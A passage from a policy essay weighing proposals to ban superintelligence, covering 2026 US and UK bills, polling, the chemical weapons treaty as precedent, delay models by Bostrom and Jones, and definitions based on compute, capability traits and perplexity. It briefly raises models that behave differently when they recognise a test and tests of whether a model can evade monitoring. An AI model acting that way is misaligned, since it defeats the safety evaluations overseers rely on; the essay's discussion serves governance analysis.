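Sunstein also describes agreements on a principle that leave unsettled what the principle requires. People who all support free speech may disagree about whether it protects a particular advertisement. Judging by the comments Hardin quotes, the signatories disagree in this way too. Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to learn how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", whereas Moore calls it "completely unnecessary". Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman who signed, committed himself to very little when he said that developers and policymakers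 "must consider the potential danger".

Nathan Labenz, another signatory, hosts the podcast Cognitive Revolution, which rebroadcast the debate between Tegmark and Ball. In his introduction to Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, he says he signed to help create common knowledge, and that nobody yet knows enough to write perfect policy language. But he doesn't love the idea of an AI regulator modelled on the FDA, which is roughly what Tegmark wants, and he concedes Ball's point that turning the Statement into effective policy won't be easy.

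The ten senators would have the same problem. Suppose four want a limit on computing power, three want compulsory testing and three want a total prohibition. A letter proposing any one of these would get at most four signatures, and each senator needs four *other* people to sign. A letter with only the words "stop superintelligence" would get all ten. But whoever drafts the bill has to choose one version, and none has more than four supporters unless some senators accept their second choice. The letter makes a compromise more likely because the senators now know that one could pass, but they still have to decide which compromise to make.

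Diplomats call deliberate vagueness *constructive ambiguity*. After the Six-Day War in 1967, the UN Security Council unanimously passed Resolution 242, which called for Israel to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". Israel took this to mean some of the territories, and the Arab states took it to mean all of them. A more precise text would probably have failed, but decades later governments were still arguing over the absence of "the" before "territories".

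Ambiguity that helps legislators agree on a criminal law can shift the consequences of their disagreement onto people outside the legislature. Governments that disagree about a resolution can keep negotiating, but a researcher who misreads a criminal law may go to prison, despite having had no part in the compromise that made it ambiguous.

### What the polls measured

The Statement's sponsors also say the public agrees with them. In the institute's poll, 64% of Americans wanted "scientific agreement" on safety and control before anyone built superintelligence, and Hardin adds that 73% supported robust regulation. At least 37% of respondents must therefore have held both views.

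The wording of the 64% finding is close to the Statement's first condition but omits the second, public buy-in. It is also easy to agree with, since few people want a dangerous technology before it is safe. People can hold this view whether they expect scientists to agree in two years or never. As Hardin summarises it, the proposition mentions no downside, such as a delayed medicine.

A second poll concerned the American bill. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and prohibit superintelligent programs permanently. Support was broad:

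| Voters | Support |
|---|---|
| All | 68% |
| Democrats | 72% |
| Independents and third-party voters | 70% |
| Republicans | 63% |

Only 25% of all voters were opposed. The proposal combined two policies, so anyone who wanted the pause but not the permanent ban had to accept or reject both. The firm also published the results two weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced their text, so respondents could not have considered its list of forbidden traits. The polls are good evidence that the aim is popular, even among Republicans, but they can't show that people would support a particular definition.

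### How the chemical weapons treaty did it

The ban on chemical weapons also began with loose wording. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", and governments argued for decades about whether that included tear gas. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans making and keeping the weapons as well as using them.

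The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Toxic chemicals and the ingredients used to make them count as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine, and their type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep tanks of chlorine, but an army that drops chlorine on a town breaks the treaty.

A factory manager would find it hard to plan around this test alone, so the convention adds three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and let inspectors see.

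| Schedule | Example | Peaceful use | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | Almost none | Each country may hold at most one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals |
| 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration above a fairly low annual amount |
| 3 | Phosgene, a First World War gas | Plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year |

Even Schedule 1 allows some scientific work. A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine doesn't have to declare them under the treaty.

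The purpose test covers chemicals that the drafters did not list. Novichok, the nerve agent used in the 2018 poisonings in Salisbury, was not in any of the schedules at the time, but using it as a weapon was already illegal. Member states added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year. Most companies can use the lists to see what they have to do, without needing a lawyer to interpret "purpose".

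Some of the ambiguity survived because the negotiators did not settle which chemicals the convention permits for "law enforcement". In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. Member states did not decide until 2021 that the police may not spray such chemicals. American prosecutors also relied on the purpose test in their case against Carol Anne Bond, who had put chemicals on a doorknob.

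Even so, the treaty is an encouraging precedent for people who want to agree on an aim first, because its broad principle now coexists with a huge chemical industry. But the precise version came 68 years after the Geneva Protocol, and the negotiators knew which weapons they wanted to abolish because armies had already used them.

The purpose test would also work badly for superintelligence. A barrel of chlorine is a weapon only if somebody means to use it as one, but campaigners fear that a superintelligence would escape the control even of people who meant well. Nearly every AI company says it wants to cure diseases, so a ban that exempted peaceful purposes would exempt nearly all of them. This is presumably why good intentions are not a defence under the British draft.

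Lists would be easier to copy, and both bills try to do this with their lists of precursors. A chemist can identify sarin from its molecular structure, but nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI system has the capacity to "deceive humans".

### Whether the detail made the ban narrower

The American bill supplied some of the missing detail eleven months after the Statement. Its sponsors did not write the Statement, but it was the first bill in Congress to turn the slogan into a prohibition.

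| | 2025 Statement | Sponsors' summary, 3 September 2026 | Bill, 23 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability that makes a system superintelligent | Significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks | Matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks | Beats human performance in most domains or tasks |
| Length of the ban | Until there is scientific consensus and public buy-in | Permanent | Permanent |
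| Less capable systems | Not covered | Temporary pause on advanced AI | Temporary pause above 10^25 calculations, and a ban on systems with precursor traits |

The final bill still covers far more than the Statement. A system that beat every person at 55 of 100 cognitive tasks and was hopeless at the other 45 would be covered by the bill but not by the Statement. Mowshowitz had expected a reasonable policy to leave AI development almost untouched for several years, but the bill would immediately pause work on the most advanced models.

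The sponsors still describe the ban in simpler terms. In the press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Casar says Congress should ban "AI systems too powerful to control". A voter could easily agree with that and be surprised that the bill also covers a university's supervised research agent.

The British draft narrowed the definition to systems that could overpower or outwit the state, but widened the ban again by covering precursor skills and automated research. In both countries, campaigners' allies added detail mainly by moving the prohibition to an earlier stage of development. This is sensible if they are right about the danger, but it makes spillover more likely.

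The change from "not yet" to "never" also strains the coalition. Bengio and Moore could both sign the Statement because it left open whether anyone should *ever* build superintelligence, but a permanent ban adopts Moore's view that no one should.

Some company employees did support the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called a ban on developing it "a positive change for the foreseeable future". Both comments endorse the bill's aim, though Scholz's sounds closer to the Statement's conditional ban than to a permanent one.

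Other allies, including Marcus and Steinhauser, withheld their support once there was a specific proposal. Marcus had signed the 2023 letter, and Steinhauser had called three weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between the American and Chinese presidents, according to Roll Call. Steve Bannon, who signed the Statement, attended the same AI conference as Sanders the week before the bill appeared. That shows a shared worry, but the bill's two lead sponsors were both from the left.

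### When a slogan can deter people

A vague petition does much less damage than a vague law because it creates no offence for prosecutors to charge or university lawyers to interpret. Alexander and Kokotajlo are therefore right that the Statement did not need a legal definition. Their defence fails when legislators copy the ambiguity into a statute, because phrases such as "most domains" and "could lead to" then determine who risks prison. The bill's sponsors can't reply that the details will come later, because the bill itself should contain them.

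A slogan could still deter investment before any law exists if people think a broad ban will follow. According to Mowshowitz, Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, called the Statement a "Stop AI" letter, although the Statement applies only to superintelligence. An investor might make the same mistake. The firm in the earlier investment example would wait if it put the chance of its project turning out to be illegal above about 4.3%, so a campaign that raised its estimate from 3% to 6% would lead it to postpone the project.

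But that firm expected an answer within a year, and a petition sets no such date. Investors who don't know when Congress will act gain little by waiting. The leading companies did not stop. Axios notes that OpenAI released Astra on the day Sanders announced the ban. This is only weak evidence about smaller firms, which have less money and less to gain from a race.

Campaigners could reduce the risk without writing a statute by saying more about which AI work they want to leave alone. The Statement's preamble praises "innovative AI tools" but doesn't explain how to tell a tool from an early step towards superintelligence. Tegmark gave two examples in the debate that Shapira hosted: AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and self-driving cars. That could somewhat reassure an investor in either, but an investor in a general-purpose research assistant would still have to guess whether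 the ban would cover it.

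## The reply that slower AI progress would be welcome

Some people would be glad to see an investor give up on a general-purpose research assistant. They think AI is improving faster than anyone can learn to control it, or faster than workers can adapt to it. If a vague ban deters more AI work than it forbids, progress slows and there is more time to do both.

The best argument for this view is that we don't know where the danger begins. If fog hides the edge of a cliff, it makes sense to put the fence a long way back, even though walkers lose some safe ground. Someone who thinks about AI this way may believe the added safety justifies the spillover onto beneficial work.

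### Who wants AI as a whole to slow down

The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for many years, makes the argument about ignorance explicitly in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper proposes a treaty to halt "all work that pushes the frontier of general AI capabilities", perhaps for decades, because nobody knows where the point of no return is. The team still wants people to keep today's beneficial applications, and hopes that its limits on research would barely affect other fields.

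PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, wants to stop companies training general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until they can guarantee safety. It also lists "other measures that effectively slow down" AI, including a ban on training systems on copyrighted material. PauseAI openly favors this ban partly for its side effect of delaying superintelligence, as well as for its help with copyright and inequality.

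The sponsors of the American bill want a general slowdown too, at least for a while. In his office's announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders promised to "immediately pause the development of increasingly powerful AI".

Other supporters of a ban say they don't want slower AI progress. According to Hardin, the 2025 Statement's signatories want controllable tools "rather than slowing down AI development". In the LabourList article *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, a British signatory argues that a law aimed at the most powerful systems could "let specialised and tool-like AI development thrive".

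None of these people asks for an unclear law. MIRI and PauseAI both propose numerical limits on training. So anyone who welcomes a chilling effect is using their reasons for a slowdown to support a method they haven't endorsed.

### What a year of delay is worth

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the danger widely known, has tried to calculate how long people should wait before building superintelligence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as hoped might save most of them.

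Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 years by giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If the only choice is to launch it now or never, launching it would increase life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97%.

Waiting becomes more attractive if safety research lowers the risk in the meantime. Let p be the chance that a launch kills everyone, and r the rate at which research reduces it. The yearly chance of dying is m₀ (1/40) before a launch and m₁ (1/1,400) after a successful one. Bostrom's model then favours waiting for as long as

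rp > m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The left side is how much safer a launch becomes each year. The right side is the loss from waiting, which is based on the number of people who die during the year, excluding those whom a failed launch would have killed anyway, with a small allowance for the life that people enjoy while they wait.

Suppose the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, which makes r about 0.105. Waiting then lowers the risk by 2.1 percentage points a year but causes a loss equivalent to 1.9 points, so it is only just worthwhile. Bostrom's answer is to wait about eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, his answer is 9.4 years. In both cases, launch comes when the risk has fallen to 18.6%.

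Few people would accept a nearly one in five chance of extinction, and the risk is worth taking in the model mainly because the gain in lifespan is so large. If superintelligence added 20 years to people's lives instead of 1,360, the same formula would give a wait of almost 11 years instead of eight months.

The model also includes only people who are already alive. Bostrom says other considerations matter, and notes that his earlier work found very long delays could be justified for the sake of future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström still objects to the paper, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

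In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version 2024), the economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-off risk of killing everyone society should accept from AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. Under one common assumption about this, society should accept a risk of up to 4.9%. Even infinite wealth would raise that figure only to 7.1%, because the same assumption puts an upper limit on how much money can benefit anyone.

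Counting medical benefits changes the result far more. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. Jones leaves out the possibility that waiting makes AI safer. Houlden's extension, *The AI Dilemma*, includes this possibility and finds that a pause is best under some assumptions.

These models concern the most powerful AI, and a legislature can't use them to decide how much to value an ordinary product. But they suggest that delaying a richer economy by a year matters much less than delaying longer lives. A vague ban that deterred work on medical AI would therefore sacrifice the more important benefit.

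### The benefits already within reach

Some of AI's medical benefits don't depend on superintelligence. Insilico Medicine used AI to find a drug target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal lung disease, and to design a drug, rentosertib. In a trial of 71 patients published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small, but people with this disease often die within a few years of diagnosis, so if a drug that works were delayed by a year, some of them would die before they could take it.

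The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued more broadly in August that the pause Sanders called for would hold back farming technology, medical breakthroughs and cyber-defence. The last claim is plausible, since both bills would outlaw the cyber-defence start-up's work. The effect on medicine would depend on which AI a pause stopped. A pause on the largest general-purpose models would leave most specialised chemistry software alone, but fear of the American bill's wording on "uplift" might still discourage work on it.

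Bostrom points out that new medicines need long trials before they reach many people, so he doubts that even AI close to human level would quickly reduce death rates. The harm from a short delay would therefore be hard to see until years later, when patients got a drug a year after they could have had it.

### Why a chilling effect is a poor brake

Delay alone doesn't make AI safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one, which is the same however slowly the move happens. Slowing down therefore exposes people to existing models for longer, and it makes the next model safer only if safety researchers use the extra time.

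A chilling effect could easily deter those researchers most, because many of them work at cautious universities and need models with traits that the American bill forbids.

Suppose universities and small groups do 40% of safety research but only 10% of the work that makes the best models more capable. Suppose also that an unclear ban halves everything they do and cuts everything the large companies do by 5%. Safety research then falls by 23%, but capability research falls by only 9.5%. If superintelligence was five years away, it is now five and a half years away. In that time, researchers do only four years and three months' worth of safety work at the old rate, nine months' worth less than they would have done without the ban.

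These figures are invented, and nobody has measured how a ban would affect each kind of AI research. But under Bostrom's formula, with a starting risk of 20%, waiting is worthwhile if safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year and not if it removes 9%. With a starting risk of 50%, waiting is worthwhile as long as research removes more than about 2.3% a year. People who think the danger is very high can therefore accept a ban that also slows safety research much more readily than people who think it is moderate.

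A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Is pausing AI possible* similarly worried that if a law were carelessly drafted, the most responsible laboratories would obey its spirit while the least responsible one looked for loopholes. This is only an opinion, but it fits the evidence that small firms and less wealthy universities lost the most under earlier restrictions. Bostrom's list of ways a pause could backfire also includes badly designed rules that slow useful applications without reducing the real risks.

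Supporters of a slowdown can reply that the leading companies hire people trained at universities and use methods that academics publish, so losses elsewhere eventually affect them too. This is probably true, but it would take years, and some of the effects would help the leading companies instead. An engineer whose start-up closes because of legal doubt may take a job at one of them, and the start-up's investors may put their money there too.

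A better reply is that employees of rich companies also fear prison. Suppose that, in the example above, this fear cut the large companies' capability work by 40%, while their safety work still fell by only 5%. Superintelligence would then be eight and a half years away, and researchers would have time for six and a half years' worth of safety work at the old pace, so the slowdown would have helped. But the law would need to frighten the people building the most powerful models much more than the colleagues who test them, and legislators have little control over that when the law is unclear.

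A slowdown caused by a vague ban would also be hard to time. Bostrom expects safety research to be most productive just after developers have a system capable of AGI and before they release it widely, because researchers can then test the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly at first and pausing near the end ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). A vague ban would do roughly the reverse, since it deters most before courts and regulators have explained it. This matters less if developers are already near the end, as Brockman's remark about Astra in Axios suggests they may be.

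People who want a slowdown to protect jobs have even less reason to rely on fear of a vague ban. Lawyers would worry about projects that look like steps towards superintelligence, whether or not those projects put people out of work. A university's automated research agent would look much more suspicious than a simple chatbot that replaced a call centre's staff.

### A slowdown that aims at the frontier

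In an open slowdown, AI companies can use the extra time for safety research. In Gan's main example, a company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then develops more capable models at the original speed. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to match that speed. It can use the rest for more safety work.

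Gan estimates that this would cut the chance of losing control of AI from 75% to 8%. Both figures depend on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than on measurements. Nobody knows how much protection a month of safety research provides.

The plan would also hurt customers, who would lose 13% of the value of the company's AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two years. If regulators knew that safety research was as productive as Gan's central case assumes, a pause of seven and a half months would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

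Hospitals and farmers could still lose a tool they rely on under an open slowdown, but they would know in advance what they were going to lose, and chemists and graduate students would not face the threat of prison. Legislators could also lengthen or end the pause as they learned more. They can't adjust a chilling effect this way, because they can't see how many people have given up, and people who have moved to another field may not come back.

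### Being open about the aim

Someone might still support a ban that sounds narrow because they privately hope it will frighten much more of the industry. This would be unfair to people who joined the campaign because they want AI tools. Johnnie Moore, for example, told the Statement's organisers that "we should rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases".

A vague ban that stopped beneficial work would also be politically risky. In the Data for Progress poll, 68% backed the American proposal. Support would fall below half if just over a quarter of those supporters changed their minds after learning that the law had also stopped medical research. Bostrom warns that people who come to see an early pause as pointless may refuse a later one that would have been useful.

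Campaigners who want a general slowdown have mostly said so openly. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the pause and the ban together, and had already proposed a moratorium on AI data centres with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sanders's office, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow AI development if other countries did the same. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had also said he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. If the people running these companies can discuss a slowdown openly, its supporters have little need to pursue one secretly through a ban on something else.

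But reassurances can also go out of date. PauseAI tells the public that almost all existing AI would remain legal under its proposal. That may be true if one counts spam filters and photo apps, but the group's 2024 proposal set the limit at GPT-4, and by 2026 the leading general-purpose models were all more powerful than that. A voter who uses one of these models every day could reasonably expect PauseAI to explain whether the next version would be legal.

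Supporters' reactions to proposed amendments would help show what they want from a ban. If they want only to prevent superintelligence, they have no reason to oppose clearer wording that protects cancer research, unless it creates a loophole. A supporter who opposes such wording because it would make researchers less afraid wants a general slowdown, and should argue for one.

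## Narrowing what the ban covers

An amendment that protected cancer research without creating a loophole would need a better definition of what is banned than either of the September 2026 bills contains. Campaigners, AI companies and their critics have suggested several definitions, and each would protect different people.

### A limit on computing power

A *compute threshold* limits how many calculations anyone may use to train a model. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's draft treaty sets two. It would ban training with more than 10^24 calculations. Training with between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval, and inspectors would monitor it. Anyone could train a smaller model without approval. People could also keep using today's models, so a hospital wouldn't lose the software that summarises its notes.

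Developers can work out how many calculations a training run will take before they start it. Inspectors can check that number because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The treaty's members would locate the existing chips, track new ones and monitor their use.

The upper limit is a tenth of the one in the American bill's pause and lower than the amount used to train some models that anyone can already download. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 calculations and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The MIRI team chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system.

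A low limit also covers some specialised scientific models. ESM3, a 2024 model that designs proteins, took slightly more than 10^24 calculations to train. Under the treaty, nobody could train another model with that much computation, even one limited to proteins. Crop-disease software would be far below even the lower limit.

A fixed threshold allows more capable models every year, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, found somewhat faster progress. The table uses the eight-month figure.

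| Time since the limit was set | What 10^24 calculations can then achieve, in calculations at the original efficiency | Limit needed to keep out the same models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 16 months | 4 × 10^24 (about DeepSeek-R1) | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| 2 years | 8 × 10^24 | 1.25 × 10^23 |
| 4 years | 6.4 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^22 |

Legislators could keep lowering the limit, but each cut would catch more specialised models like ESM3.

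Something similar has already happened with a higher threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish added that the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside the rules. Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10^25.

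In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for treaties that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because smaller, unmonitored groups may soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26.

In response, the MIRI team proposes also restricting research into better algorithms and letting the treaty's members change the limits. The team says the research restrictions would narrowly target work that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to enforce. Inspectors would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers.

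This closes the gap but gives up much of the threshold's advantage. A graduate student who finds a way to train models with half the computation helps the crop-disease company and probably also brings superintelligence closer. The threshold alone would allow that research, but a ban on research that "advances towards" superintelligence might not. That wording is as vague as anything in the American bill.

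Developers could also stay under a training limit and use the computation elsewhere. They might train several models just below the limit and combine them, or let a finished model reason for longer before it answers. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were already turning to longer reasoning while lawmakers still assumed progress came from larger training runs.

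### Requiring several traits at once

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposes a three-part test in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). The test measures a system's autonomy (how far it acts without human direction), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Aguirre thinks the main danger comes from systems strong in all three, and that systems without one of them can be useful tools.

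Under the American bill, by contrast, any one of six traits makes a system illegal. This difference matters a great deal to a developer who is unsure what the traits mean. Suppose the developer is 80% sure of being on the safe side of each trait, and the doubts are independent. Under Aguirre's test, the system is illegal only if the developer is wrong about all three traits, a 0.8% chance (0.2^3). Under the American bill, it is illegal if the developer is wrong about any of the six, a 74% chance (1 − 0.8^6).

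The firm in the earlier investment example would start work at once only if it was about 95.7% sure that its project was lawful. If its doubts about each trait were independent, it would be 99.2% sure under Aguirre's test and would go ahead, even though it found every trait vague. The doubts are probably not independent, because a court that reads one trait broadly may read the others broadly too. If it always did, the risk that the project was unlawful would be 20% under both laws.

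The narrower ban would not cover most of the six invented projects. The theorem prover, the drug-discovery model and the chip-design software are too narrow, and the alignment group's open model is probably not autonomous or capable enough. The cyber-defence start-up could keep a model that only broke into networks, but a retrained version of a leading general-purpose model would be more likely to be covered. Ball's mathematical system is probably general and intelligent enough to meet two parts of the test. Its makers might keep it legal by having people direct its research, although this would slow the research.

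In September 2026, Aguirre proposed wording that would exempt narrow tools, as well as systems far less capable than the most advanced AI of the day. University groups would benefit because they mostly work with smaller models and would no longer have to argue about whether one of them counts as general.

But AI systems keep improving, so if the law compares a system with the best one at the time, a system it forbids today could become legal once somebody builds a better one, perhaps abroad. If the law instead compares systems with the best one on the day it passed, the threshold stays fixed, but somebody has to measure how capable that system was.

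The test may also miss an AI system that does only AI research. Its makers could argue that it is narrow, but it might design a system with all three traits. Autonomy is also easy to add later. A company could sell a general-purpose model that only answers questions, and a customer could write a short program that feeds the answers back as new instructions. The law could cover models that people can easily convert, as the sponsors' summary of the American bill did, but then the makers of open models would again have to predict what strangers might do.

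### A limit on measured ability

OpenAI has suggested a number that could replace some of these judgements. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a model that always gives it one in two has a perplexity of 2. Researchers usually quote the logarithm of perplexity, called *loss*.

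Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) for using perplexity to compare models from different companies. He expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss falls to about 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI.

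Eight days later OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, and those limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. They proposed an agreement among companies, but a legislature could adopt the same measure.

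Most people could easily comply with a perplexity limit. Software that recognises diseased wheat doesn't predict text at all, and a university's small language model would predict text far too poorly to come near the limit. A large developer can estimate a big model's loss from smaller models, so it would usually know in advance whether a training run was lawful.

The trouble is that perplexity describes a model at an early stage. Developers first *pretrain* it to predict text, and then use reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for doing tasks well, to teach it skills such as writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that perplexity doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures Kaplan used, with scores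 from Anthropic's version of an index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A legal minimum loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A limit on loss might also encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which could make their models less safe.

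Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress came from later stages. Pretraining has improved quickly since then, so a limit on it would slow companies down more now than it would have in 2024.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* compares 19 open models to estimate how much progress would continue under a limit. Capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same ratio holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure about, three years of progress under a limit would equal about 19 months without one.

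Companies could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity and could still be extremely capable. They think that auditors would probably catch such crude tricks, but that it may be unclear whether some other changes to training count as cheating.

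Larsen and colleagues also warn that companies would keep discovering better algorithms while the limit was in force, and could advance very quickly once it was lifted or broken. They still support a limit because it would buy some time and could lead to better rules.

An industry agreement can work despite these problems because its members can amend it, but a criminal law would leave less room for error. Davidmanheim notes that companies divide text into pieces of different sizes, which changes their scores if nobody corrects for it. Unless the law specified the text and the correction in advance, an engineer could face prison because of how a program splits up words.

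Kaplan would add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would work inside the laboratories. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise argues that AI's share of the work of building new models deserves at least as much attention as the usual performance scores.

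A limit on the finished model's test score would cover o3, but nobody can be certain of a model's score until the model exists. If the law banned possessing any model above a certain score, a company could break it simply by running the test.

### Making developers show that a system is safe

In the debate that Shapira hosted, Tegmark explained how a law could work without defining superintelligence. The law could list harms that society won't accept and require companies to persuade independent experts that their systems won't cause them. For example, a company might have to show that its model won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons, or that people can keep it under control. If the company couldn't show this, the regulator would refuse permission.

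Tegmark's example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused babies to be born without arms or legs. He thought banning drugs that cause missing limbs would have been a silly response, because the next drug might damage the kidneys instead.

Tegmark wrongly said that thalidomide had harmed over 100,000 American babies. It harmed roughly 10,000 babies, nearly all in other countries. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety before doctors linked it to birth defects. The true story supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does, because Kelsey kept the drug off the American market without having to define the harm in advance.

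Ball replied that regulators don't usually ask companies to prove a negative. The Federal Aviation Administration asks a manufacturer for positive statements about a plane's parts, such as that the metal in a turbine meets a technical standard, rather than proof that the plane won't crash. Tegmark answered that the government ultimately wants to know something like the average number of flying hours before a failure. He said nuclear companies must likewise calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years, and may choose any design that achieves this.

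Tegmark is right that showing a risk to be small is different from proving that nothing will go wrong. But engineers can calculate the risk of a meltdown because they know how often pumps and valves fail. An AI model has no comparable parts, so its developer would mostly have to test the whole model. If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model gives dangerous help less than once in a million requests, the developer would need about three million tests without a failure. Even those tests would prove little if the model behaved differently when it recognised a test.

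A regulator who insisted on such evidence might approve hardly anything, while one who accepted much less would approve more of the beneficial systems but might also approve a dangerous one.

Tegmark would require developers to apply if "plausible experts think" their system "could cause harm". The crop-disease company could ignore this requirement, but some experts might reasonably worry about the drug-discovery model. Developers would have to guess what experts might fear instead of asking whether their system was a superintelligence.

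Ball also predicted that the regulator's job would grow. AI is used in almost every industry, and he doubted that democratic politics would limit the regulator to extinction risks. He expected rules such as a requirement that models not cause job losses, which established businesses could use to keep out new technology. Legislators could make this less likely by listing the harms in the statute, so that only a later legislature, and not the regulator, could add unemployment.

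Ball would rather let companies release new technology as long as they don't act with reckless disregard or gross negligence. He pointed out that American law regulates the restaurant that sells a sandwich but not the computers it uses to order the ham. His approach would deter very little lawful work, but a company might run a dangerous system for its own research without releasing it. Ball also accepts that lawsuits would come too late if AI caused an extinction.

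### Banning the attempt

A ban could also punish only people who knowingly try to build superintelligence. All six invented projects would then be lawful, since nobody running them is trying to build it. Most people know what they are trying to do, so they could tell whether the ban covers them without asking a lawyer. The exact definition would also matter less, because someone who openly aims to beat every human at everything would have little basis for claiming that the boundary is unclear.

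Prosecutors would have some easy cases at first, such as one against Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024 and named for what it aims to build. But a company can change its name, tell its engineers to stop using the word in emails, and carry on with the same work.

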